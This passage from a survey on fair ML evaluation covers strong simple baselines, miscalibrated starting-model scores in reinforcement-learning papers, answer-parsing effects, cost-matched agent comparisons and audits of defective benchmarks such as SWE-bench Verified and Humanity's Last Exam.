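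Simpler methods have also done surprisingly well in other fields. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples. In recommendation, such as suggesting products or films, Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) re-evaluated seven neural methods whose results they could reproduce, and found that simpler rules of thumb often outperformed six of them. In long-range time-series forecasting, Zeng and colleagues found that single-layer linear models outperformed Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, across nine datasets. On 45 datasets of ordinary tables, Grinsztajn and colleagues found that methods based on decision trees outperformed neural networks at medium data sizes, even after an extensive search over settings.

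McGreivy and Hakim's audit of fluid-flow solvers adds the condition that the two methods have to run at the same accuracy when the claim is about speed.

In software engineering, Menzies and colleagues tested simulated annealing, a search method from 1983 that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. With its original settings, it matched or beat more elaborate search methods on 20 tasks, such as configuring a program to run faster. They also wrote a 30-line text filter for finding relevant papers in literature reviews. On three of four collections, it found as many relevant papers as an established tool did, using about a third as many labelled examples. On the fourth, it started faster but ended up missing papers that the tool found. Menzies and colleagues limit their claims to data in tables and do not expect simple methods to do as well at generating text or recognising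 images and speech.

We can't tell from these studies how often simple methods win, because researchers tend to re-examine results they already distrust, and a re-examination that confirms the original result makes a less interesting paper. To get a better estimate, researchers would need to choose the published results before building the baselines.

### Baselines written by a language model

Ellington and colleagues built simple competitors for 36 prediction tasks from papers published in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. Each paper had introduced a deep learning method, for example to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. They chose the tasks without regard to how well any baseline did, then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write a competitor for each one.

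To compare tasks with different measures, they define simple baseline strength:

simple baseline strength = (*simple baseline* − *trivial predictor*) / (*deep learning method* − *trivial predictor*)

Each term is a score on the task. The trivial predictor is a zero-skill baseline, such as always predicting the average of the training data. A strength of 0 means the simple baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 or more means it matches or beats the deep learning method. In one task, on how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor's answers have a correlation of 0.862 with the measurements, and the published method's have 0.973. A simple model with a correlation of 0.95 would have a strength of about 0.8, although its correlation would be 98% of the published method's.

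The formula has the same form as the share of headroom, but with the published result in place of the ceiling. It measures how much of the reported progress a simpler method can reproduce, but not how much room for improvement is left.

Claude attempted each task five times, starting from scratch each time. In each attempt it could write and run a single script. The script had half an hour on four processor cores, with no internet access or pretrained models. The median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published method.

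The mean is lower because six tasks had a strength below 50%. All six supplied raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates, which a general-purpose method cannot use as directly as a table of features. But several other tasks with the same kinds of input had a strength close to 100%, so this explains only part of the difference. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

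The most obvious objection is that Claude could often see the score it had to match, since it read the documentation in every attempt and for at least 23 tasks this included the published result. Seeing the score helped less than it might seem, because Claude had no access to the test answers and a single run gave it no chance to adjust the model until it hit the target. A second experiment on nine tasks also provides some direct evidence. Claude worked without the documentation, and the researchers masked the scores in the paper's text. The median strength was 88% with the full paper and 82% with no paper.

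Four tasks appeared in both experiments, and the results agreed on three of them. On the fourth, inferring finger forces from nerve and muscle recordings, the strength dropped from 101% to 15%. The documentation for that task had included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement. Advice on how to set up the problem probably helped far more than knowing the score to beat, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

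A more serious limit is that the baselines weren't always simple. The instructions asked for a reasonable baseline, and only the restrictions on time and hardware kept it modest. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. When a PyTorch script matches a published result, it shows that half an hour of general-purpose modelling is enough. That is evidence against a claim that the paper's particular architecture was needed, but it doesn't show that deep learning was unnecessary.

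The comparison has other flaws. Ellington and colleagues used the published scores instead of rerunning the deep learning methods, and for 13 tasks they compared a result from one split of the data with a published figure from several splits. Claude may have seen some of the papers or datasets in training. All the tasks came from papers with public data, and those papers may be better or worse than others. The 12 matches are therefore not reliable verdicts on individual papers, but with a median of 95.5%, the errors would have to be large to change the general conclusion.

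In the same experiment, Claude estimated each model's score on validation data, and in 102 of 153 attempts the estimate was higher than the test score. Such estimates are too optimistic to report as results, but they worked well for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best estimate gave a mean strength of 92%, almost as high as the 93% from picking by test score. On the nine tasks of the second experiment, five hours of repeated revision raised the mean strength from 88% to 96%. The increase was not statistically significant, and the longer runs also differed in that Claude could see the published scores. Reviewers could run the half-hour version for many papers that make accuracy claims, and keep the longer one for cases where the comparison is close.

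### A preregistered test of synthetic data

Shrivastava studied programs that generate artificial patient records. Hospitals often cannot share real records, and it is hoped that artificial ones with the same statistical patterns could replace them. Shrivastava wrote down the hypothesis, methods and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison after seeing the results. The study measured the usefulness of the artificial records by training ordinary classifiers on them and testing those classifiers on real data. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

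The comparison includes three neural generators and four simpler methods. Shrivastava calls all four simpler methods "trivial baselines", but they differ a lot in strength. One draws each column independently and scores close to 0.5, which makes it a zero-skill baseline. The strongest are two versions of SMOTE, which are strong simple baselines when tuned as described above. SMOTE dates from 2002 and creates a new record by interpolating between a real record and a similar one.

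The main experiment used eight public datasets, cut down to sizes between 200 and 20,000 rows, and tested three neural generators on each. In 23 of the 24 pairings of generator and dataset, the generator never beat the best simple method by more than the variation between runs. The one exception occurred at 500 rows and disappeared at the next size up. The best simple method beat all three generators in 40 of the 49 combinations of dataset and size, including every combination with at least 2,000 rows. Shrivastava had expected the simple methods to have their largest advantage on the smallest datasets, but found the opposite.

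The scores for real data explain why the margins at small sizes are so narrow. With 200 rows, the best simple method scored at most 0.017 below a fresh sample of real records on every dataset, and it scored above the sample on two. If real records are roughly the ceiling, a neural generator had almost no room to do better. Shrivastava therefore claims only that there is no measurable reason to prefer the neural generators at small sizes, and considers the margins too small to show that the simple methods are better.

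The networks may also have performed worse than they could have, because Shrivastava did not tune how long they trained, and one of them often used training batches larger than the whole dataset. The simple methods did less well on four medical datasets that were small to begin with. A neural generator came first on two of these and tied for first on another. Four datasets are too few to settle the question, but they are closer to the intended use than a large survey cut down to 200 rows.

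A hospital also needs to protect patients' privacy. SMOTE's records stay close to real ones, which makes them useful for training classifiers but puts privacy at risk. An attack designed to detect whether a given person's record was in the training data scored 0.74 against SMOTE and between 0.50 and 0.57 against the three networks, where 0.5 means no leak. A hospital that wants artificial records to protect privacy might reasonably choose one of the networks, even though SMOTE did better on the main measure.

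### The dispute over single-cell models

A dispute in biology is also mainly about the choice of measure. Researchers can switch a gene off in a cell, or make it more active, and then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so researchers want to predict the results. Several teams have built foundation models to do this, pretrained on data from many cells.

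Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods, on changes to one or two genes. None of the seven did better than the simple methods. One of these was a linear model, which *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives as

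**X** ≈ **G** **W** **P**ᵀ + **b**

Here **X** is the average activity of each gene after each change, **G** describes every gene by a short list of numbers, **P** does the same for every change, and **b** is an offset. Fitting the model means finding the **W** that minimizes the squared error, which a laptop can do quickly.

Even simpler methods do well. *Systema*, a framework for evaluating these predictions, includes a baseline that predicts the average activity over all altered cells, whichever gene the experimenters changed. For changes to two genes, a second baseline averages the results of changing each one alone. On ten datasets, these baselines performed about as well as three established models. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep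 learning models.

These results were surprising partly because earlier work had used a different constant answer. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the three established models, tested it on single-gene changes against an older neural model, a linear method based on a network of gene interactions, and the assumption that nothing changes. Altered cells tend to differ from untouched ones in ways that many of the alterations share. The average over altered cells captures these shared differences without any knowledge of the gene in question, which makes it a stronger baseline than "no change", even though "no change" sounds like the natural zero-skill baseline.

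Miller and colleagues replied in 2025 that badly calibrated metrics had made the simple baselines look better than they were. Suppose, for example, that switching off a certain gene moves 10 out of 1,000 genes by 2 units each, relative to the average altered cell. A baseline that predicts the average altered cell misses all ten changes, for a total squared error of 10 × 2² = 40. A model that gets all ten exactly right but is off by 0.3 on each of the other 990 has a total squared error of 990 × 0.3² ≈ 89. The baseline's error is less than half the model's, even though only the model found the genes that responded.

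The objection is sound in principle, but it doesn't show that the existing models find the right genes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that several newer benchmarks have looked for metrics on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Searching for such metrics has the same problem as reporting the best of many prompts, since a model that is no better overall will score higher on some of them by luck. The review recommends choosing the metric to suit the intended application. A biologist who wants ten candidate genes for the next experiment needs those ten to be right and can tolerate small errors elsewhere. A metric that concentrates on the genes that respond would therefore be fair to both sides, if the researchers choose it before they see the scores.

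## Measuring the starting model fairly

Unlike a simple competitor, the starting model already exists, but researchers can still measure it carelessly. A new training method or agent design then gets credit for gains that a better prompt, more tolerant answer-reading code, different sampling settings or more computation would have given the starting model. (In tests for dangerous capabilities, the same neglect makes a model look safer than it is.)

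In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. With its default prompt, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Training it on random rewards for about a day on eight graphics processors raised the score by 21.4 points. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reported that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the score by 15 points without training, even though the model could not run code.

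### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In spring 2025, several teams reported that this worked with surprisingly little information in the rewards. Some used a single training example, others rewarded the model for being confident, and Shao and colleagues assigned rewards at random.

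In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an analysis of seven papers that reported gains from reinforcement learning. Without running new experiments, they compared each paper's score for the starting model with either the developer's official figure or the standardised measurements in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). In most of the papers, the reported starting score was much too low. In several, the trained model scored below what others had measured for the starting model.

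The table applies their method to five MATH-500 results. The figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from a summary of the analysis by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*. The other scores before and after training come from Shao and colleagues.

| Starting model | Training | Reported before | Reported after | Corrected baseline | Reported gain | Gain over corrected baseline |
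|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Correct rewards | 49.4 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Random rewards | 49.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rewards for answer format only | 49.4 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | One example | 36.0 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One example | 41.6 | 54.8 | 64.6 | 13.2 | −9.8 |

With the ceiling provisionally set at 100%, the correction in the first row reduces the share of headroom from 58% to 40%. Two other rows need caveats. Chandak and colleagues worked from an earlier draft of *Spurious Rewards*, which gave a gain of 16.4 points for the format reward, enough to put the third row slightly above zero. The last row shows an attempt by Shao and colleagues to repeat another team's method with one part left out. When they tested that team's own trained model, it scored 71.2,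 6.6 points above the corrected baseline.

Chandak and colleagues could only guess why the starting scores were low, and Baobao Algorithm Notes lists the suspected faults. In one paper, the starting model lost marks for not following an unusual answer format, and with the standard format it did better than the trained model. Other papers set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, at or near zero, although this can hurt performance.

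Some of the official figures come from prompts with worked examples, whereas the papers' prompts had none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison is not fully fair. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few worked examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

### 49% or 64%

In the comments on the analysis, a reader questioned the corrected baseline of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The developers had reported 55.4% with four worked examples in the prompt, so 49% without examples seemed believable to the reader. The authors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, not the 500-problem subset, and that two other papers had measured 63.6% and 64.8% on the subset.

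Both sides had a real measurement. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers the code could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| The prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| The prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
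| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Unreadable answers explain only part of the spread, since the prompt with the most readable answers did not get the best score. The 68.8% score is also not a good estimate of what a sensible prompt would achieve. Other random text did not always help, so the score probably partly reflects a lucky choice of prompt.

The reader's other, more serious objection was that Chandak and colleagues had replaced the score before training but kept the score after training, which came from a different setup. If a better setup added 15 points to every model, the trained models would improve just as much and the original gains would stand. The right check was to run each model before and after training in the same setup. Chandak and colleagues agreed in principle, but as far as they knew the papers had not released the trained models. They also accepted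 the reader's milder summary of their case, that the seven papers do not provide enough evidence for their conclusions. The analysis supports only that claim, not the stronger one that the methods have no effect.

The flat-shift explanation is unlikely in its extreme form. If it were true, the model trained on correct rewards would score about 93%, ten points above the version that Qwen's developers fine-tuned themselves. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training with each prompt, and three of the prompts, including the default and the one from SimpleRL-Zoo, led to similar final scores. A better prompt raised the starting score by up to 14 points but barely changed the final score, so most of the correction in the table's first row is probably justified. The experiment is not quite the check the reader asked for, because each model was trained and tested with the same prompt. It also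 covers only one of the seven papers.

### Testing both versions in one setup

Hochlehnert and colleagues made the comparison the reader wanted, but for a different group of models, whose weights were public. They first measured how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to training. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices a model makes as it writes. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions worth 3.3 percentage points each, scores varied by 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved them by up to 8.

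They then tested the starting models and the trained versions with the same software and hardware. They averaged ten runs on the smallest tests and three on the others, and chose temperature and similar settings separately for each method. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 84.9 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
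| Open-RS1 | 85.1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 87.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model)** | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |

R1-Distill had already learned from the reasoning of a much larger model, and further reinforcement learning usually added little. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only version of R1-Distill with solid gains across the tests.

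The three trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained between 12 and 15 points on MATH-500. These gains are real, because the starting model and the trained versions were measured in the same setup. They are also close to the 14-point gain from correct rewards in *Spurious Rewards* after the baseline is corrected. But none of the three gained more than 2 points on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

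Using the same setup for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the setup may suit one of them better. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how this happens with the code that reads answers. Training on mathematics teaches a model to put its final answer in a box, the format the checking program looks for. The starting model often writes "The correct answer is B" instead, so code that reads only boxes misses its answer even when it is right.

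Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, first with answer-reading code from public repositories and then with new code that accepts both answer styles. On 500 school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's measured gain from training was 30.6 points with code that reads only boxed answers, 9.8 with the new code, and 1.0 with another public program that also reads letters in the text. Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the new code reduced the average reported gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, a drop of 82%. When language models read the answers instead, the drop was 77%.

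The problem is much smaller in some comparisons. On free-form mathematics, both versions nearly always used the box, so the choice between box-only and more tolerant code hardly mattered. Almost none of the gain disappeared for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. The 82% shows that a shared setup can produce most of a gain by itself, but it is not an estimate of how far published gains are inflated, because Lyu generated the outputs with new prompts and applied some of the programs to benchmarks they were not written for.

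### When random rewards help

Shao and colleagues suspect that training on random rewards can improve a model because of a side effect of the training algorithm. The algorithm limits how far one update can change each token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a limit of 20%, the cap for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit never stops that token from rising. A token with a probability of 0.02 can't rise above 0.024. Random rewards push probabilities in both directions, but the limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so the model's existing habits get stronger.

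Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Models from other families lack this useful behavior, and random rewards usually failed to help them. In the revised abstract of February 2026, the team states that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

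Others dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes contamination as a cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also cites work that found the side effect too small to matter and attributed the gains to the strength of the model. The review treats the question as open.

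Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested when the surprising results hold. Their hypothesis is that weak rewards work if the model can already do the task. They measure this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimate for that question is

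pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C counts the ways to choose *k* answers, as before. A model that gets 4 of 16 attempts right has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@8 of 96%. Training could raise its ordinary score a lot just by making it produce the correct answer more consistently.

Wu and colleagues used several kinds of reward to train two models on mathematics and logic puzzles. In the table, "Operation" is a set of exercises that use newly defined mathematical operations, and SynLogic is a collection of synthetic puzzles.

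| Model | Test | Could already do it (high pass@*k*) | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | Yes | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | Yes | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SynLogic | No | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | No | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Operation | Yes | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SynLogic | No | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

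Random rewards mostly helped where pass@*k* was high, while correct rewards helped everywhere. The Operation results suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation, because neither model could complete any of those questions from partial text.

The study has a baseline problem of its own. It reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% on MATH-500 before training and 57.5% after training with random rewards, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% before training. A model that knows the material but has a poor prompt would also tend to have a high pass@*k* and a low ordinary score, so a better prompt might have produced some of these gains.

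The comparison between rewards is more reliable than the gains over the starting model, because all the trained versions went through the same training and testing. Random rewards act like a placebo in a drug trial. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.5 points higher on MATH-500 with correct rewards than with random ones, and on SynLogic the difference was 32.4 points. Neither figure depends on the starting score. A team that suspects its training mainly brings out behavior the model already had could include a random-reward run as an extra baseline.

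### A standard method weakened by bugs

A baseline that requires training can also be weak because of faulty software. The standard way to build a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Several teams proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than the standard sequence. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the advantage to two bugs in widely used training software.

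The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that saves memory by processing each batch of training data in pieces. It should add up the corrections from all the pieces before updating the model, but in one memory-saving mode it used only the corrections from the first piece. The smaller bug, in the program OpenRLHF, averaged the error within each piece and then averaged those averages. A piece with 100 tokens therefore counted as much as one with 900, which gave each token in the shorter piece nine times the weight. The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the baseline, because the mixed methods ran on other software that it did not affect.

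Fixing only the smaller bug raised the average score of SFT alone from 48.3 to 49.1. Fixing only the larger one raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. An independent program without either bug gave 53.8, which is good evidence that the repairs were correct.

One team's SFT baseline was weak because of its training settings rather than a bug. The team had used a learning rate ten times lower than the others did. With better settings, its margin over SFT alone shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

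On six mathematics tests, the corrected two-stage method averaged 57.0, which is 3.8 points above the best published score for a mixed method. A shorter version with a tenth of the reinforcement learning steps still averaged 55.6. Training the shorter version took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for two of the mixed methods, so greater computation does not explain the standard two-stage method's advantage.

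The margin was much larger for Llama 3.1 8B, at 22.2 points, but this figure is less reliable because the best competing score came from another paper that used a simpler prompt format. When Limozin and colleagues retrained two other mixed methods themselves, both did far worse than the standard one, so the direction of the result is probably right. They acknowledge that mixed training might help a model that had first gone through correct SFT, which they did not test. On tests outside mathematics, one mixed method still had a higher published average, at 62.5 against 59.9.

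### Comparing agents at equal cost

An agent can easily raise its score by calling the model many times for each task, which costs more. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that agent comparisons should control for cost, since researchers could otherwise top a leaderboard by building extremely expensive agents. It introduced three simple baseline agents and found that repeated attempts with a plain model rivalled much more elaborate designs. It also recommended plotting accuracy against cost to show which agents are most accurate for a given budget.

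Suppose a simple agent costs $1 per task and solves 40% of tasks, while an elaborate one costs $3 and solves 60%. For $3, the simple agent can make three attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 3 this is 78%, so the simple agent wins. But the same 40% could come from an agent that solves half the tasks 80% of the time and the other half never. Three attempts would then solve only about 50%, and the elaborate agent would win. Experimenters have to run the repeated attempts to find out which case applies. The agent also needs a legitimate way to recognise a successful attempt, such as tests supplied with the task. If the experimenters use the answer key to pick the best attempt, the simple agent gets help that no real user would have.

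*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents for attacking and defending computer systems, uses a spending limit as its main control. The agents share a basic design, and only the tools differ between attack and defence. Because the software records spending throughout, one set of runs gives the success rate at every budget up to the limit. An agent that solves a task after spending $1.40 counts as successful at any budget of $1.40 or more.

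The agents in that study had no information about their budgets. This keeps the calculation simple but may understate what they could do with less money, since an agent told it had only $1 might skip some of its checks. Prices also complicate the comparison because they change over time and differ between providers. Dollars are the right unit for choosing which agent to buy, but to find out whether a new agent design is better, it makes more sense to use the same model and match the number of tokens.

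*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the agent software as part of what the test measures and notes that restrictive software can cap a model's score. If researchers develop the software around a new model and then run the old model in it, the old model may score lower than it did in its own software. To claim that the new model is better, they should test both models in both sets of software.

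### A procedure for measuring the starting model

1. Reproduce the developer's own figure first, on the same version of the test and with the same prompt, worked examples and settings. If the result is several points too low, find out why before any training begins. Lyu also recommends reporting the share of the starting model's answers that the answer-reading code can find, which takes one run and would reveal a formatting problem early.

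2. Test both models in one setup. Try the same number of prompts and temperatures for each, on questions kept separate from the final test. If the models need different settings, report each model's best result alongside the shared one. Then score the stored outputs again with different answer-reading code.

3. Match the computation, including token limits, number of attempts and tools. When comparing training methods, match or at least report the training computation too. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) identifies unequal budgets as one reason why reported gains are hard to trust. Another is that training can turn "I don't know" into a confident guess, so it helps to report how many questions each model left unanswered.

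4. Repeat the test over several seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests such as AIME. This reduces the noise from sampling, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 questions, which calls for a confidence interval. Training needs repeating as well. The hardware and batch size should stay fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing them can alter a model's answers even when it always picks the most probable token.

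5. Release the trained model and both models' answers to every question, as Chandak and colleagues asked. Other people can then check the answer reading without repeating the training, as Lyu did on a laptop. They can also run the trained model with a better prompt, which would have settled the reader's objection about the flat 15 points.

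## Auditing a benchmark for questions that cannot be answered

The shares of headroom calculated so far use a provisional ceiling of 100%. To find the real ceiling, someone has to read the questions and count the defective ones. Several groups did this for well-known benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and some found defects in more than a quarter of the questions.

### Five kinds of defect

The most obvious defect is a wrong answer key. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, asks for the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, but its key is −√2. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces this to an error in the final arithmetic and gives the correct answer as 2 − √2.

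If a program generated the answer key, the program's bugs carry over into the key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks in which a system has to apply written rules to a case. One of them covers income tax. Under the form's rules, the taxpayer enters zero if a certain line is negative, but the program kept the negative number. As a result, the key shows a refund of $387 for one taxpayer who, under the form's rules, has to pay $703. Correcting this error changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key.

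Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found a school mathematics question about a curve defined by a set of equations, but the text doesn't include the equations, so a model can only guess.

An answer key can also list only one of several valid answers. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, includes one that requires splitting a matrix into two factors by a standard method. Mathematicians use two sign conventions for the last column, and both give the same product. The problem did not specify a convention, and the tests accepted only one.

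In the fourth kind of defect, the question and key are sound but the scoring code rejects correct answers. One physics grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal. Xiao and Cai found a tax benchmark whose scoring code deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Rescoring the same answers with corrected code raised the share accepted by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

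The last kind is a test that accepts incomplete work. In an office simulation, an agent has to tell each manager what equipment costs in total and whether the budget covers it. The scoring code checks only the totals. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but the wrong budget decisions, and the replies got full marks. In another benchmark, an agent has to schedule requests no more than an hour apart, but the code allows gaps of up to 24 hours.

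Wrong answer keys, missing information, unlisted valid answers and overly strict tests usually lower a capable model's score, and they lower the ceiling too. A model can still pass an affected question if it guesses the unstated convention or makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the key. Tests that accept incomplete work raise scores. They don't change the ceiling, because a complete solution would have passed anyway, but they make weak systems look closer to it.

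### Choosing which questions to read

Reading every question takes a lot of expert time, so auditors usually use models to pick out suspicious ones. Vendrow and colleagues tested several leading models on fifteen older benchmarks and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to errors in the benchmark. In the most extreme case, they removed 352 of the 600 questions in a test about photographs.

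The cleaned sets are called "platinum benchmarks", meaning that a score of 100% should be attainable. On most of them, no model reached it. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" refers to, several models chose the pen instead of the coffee. On the original benchmarks, people had tended to blame such errors on bad questions.

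Vendrow and colleagues point out that their count of defects is a lower bound, because they did not read questions on which every model agreed with the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used a narrower filter on medical exams. They flagged a question only if all twelve of their models missed it and at least eight gave the same answer. This is an easy way to find wrong keys, though the models may all have learned the same mistake.

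OpenAI also started from failures when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on problem reports from open-source projects. The model sees the report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. The set came from a 2024 cleaning in which three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of only the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

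The engineers found defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them the tests required details of one particular solution, in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 7 had other faults. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses another name fails with an import error.

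The 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. Nobody reread the other 362, which probably have a much lower defect rate because o3 solved them consistently. But tasks with lenient tests would tend to be among those 362, and the audit could not have found them there. OpenAI also found signs of contamination, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. For its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents that could run the code reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by engineers, with five assigned to each task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The Decoder's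 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

This filter examined the tests themselves, so it could also catch lenient ones. Insufficient testing was the problem the engineers named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A task with lenient tests counts as broken, but a model can still pass it. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks, more than the 72.6% that the agents had not classed as broken, so they must have passed some that the agents had classed as broken. Lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements and contamination could all have contributed.

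### Audits of hard science questions

Wrong answer keys are more likely when few people can check them. The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* that the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully. The research organisation FutureHouse compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature, using AI analysis and human review, and found about 29% of them wrong or misleading. It then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

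In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at each, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 revised questions had scoring problems. The revisions raised seven models' scores by about 8 to 12 points on the text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose text or answer key had changed.

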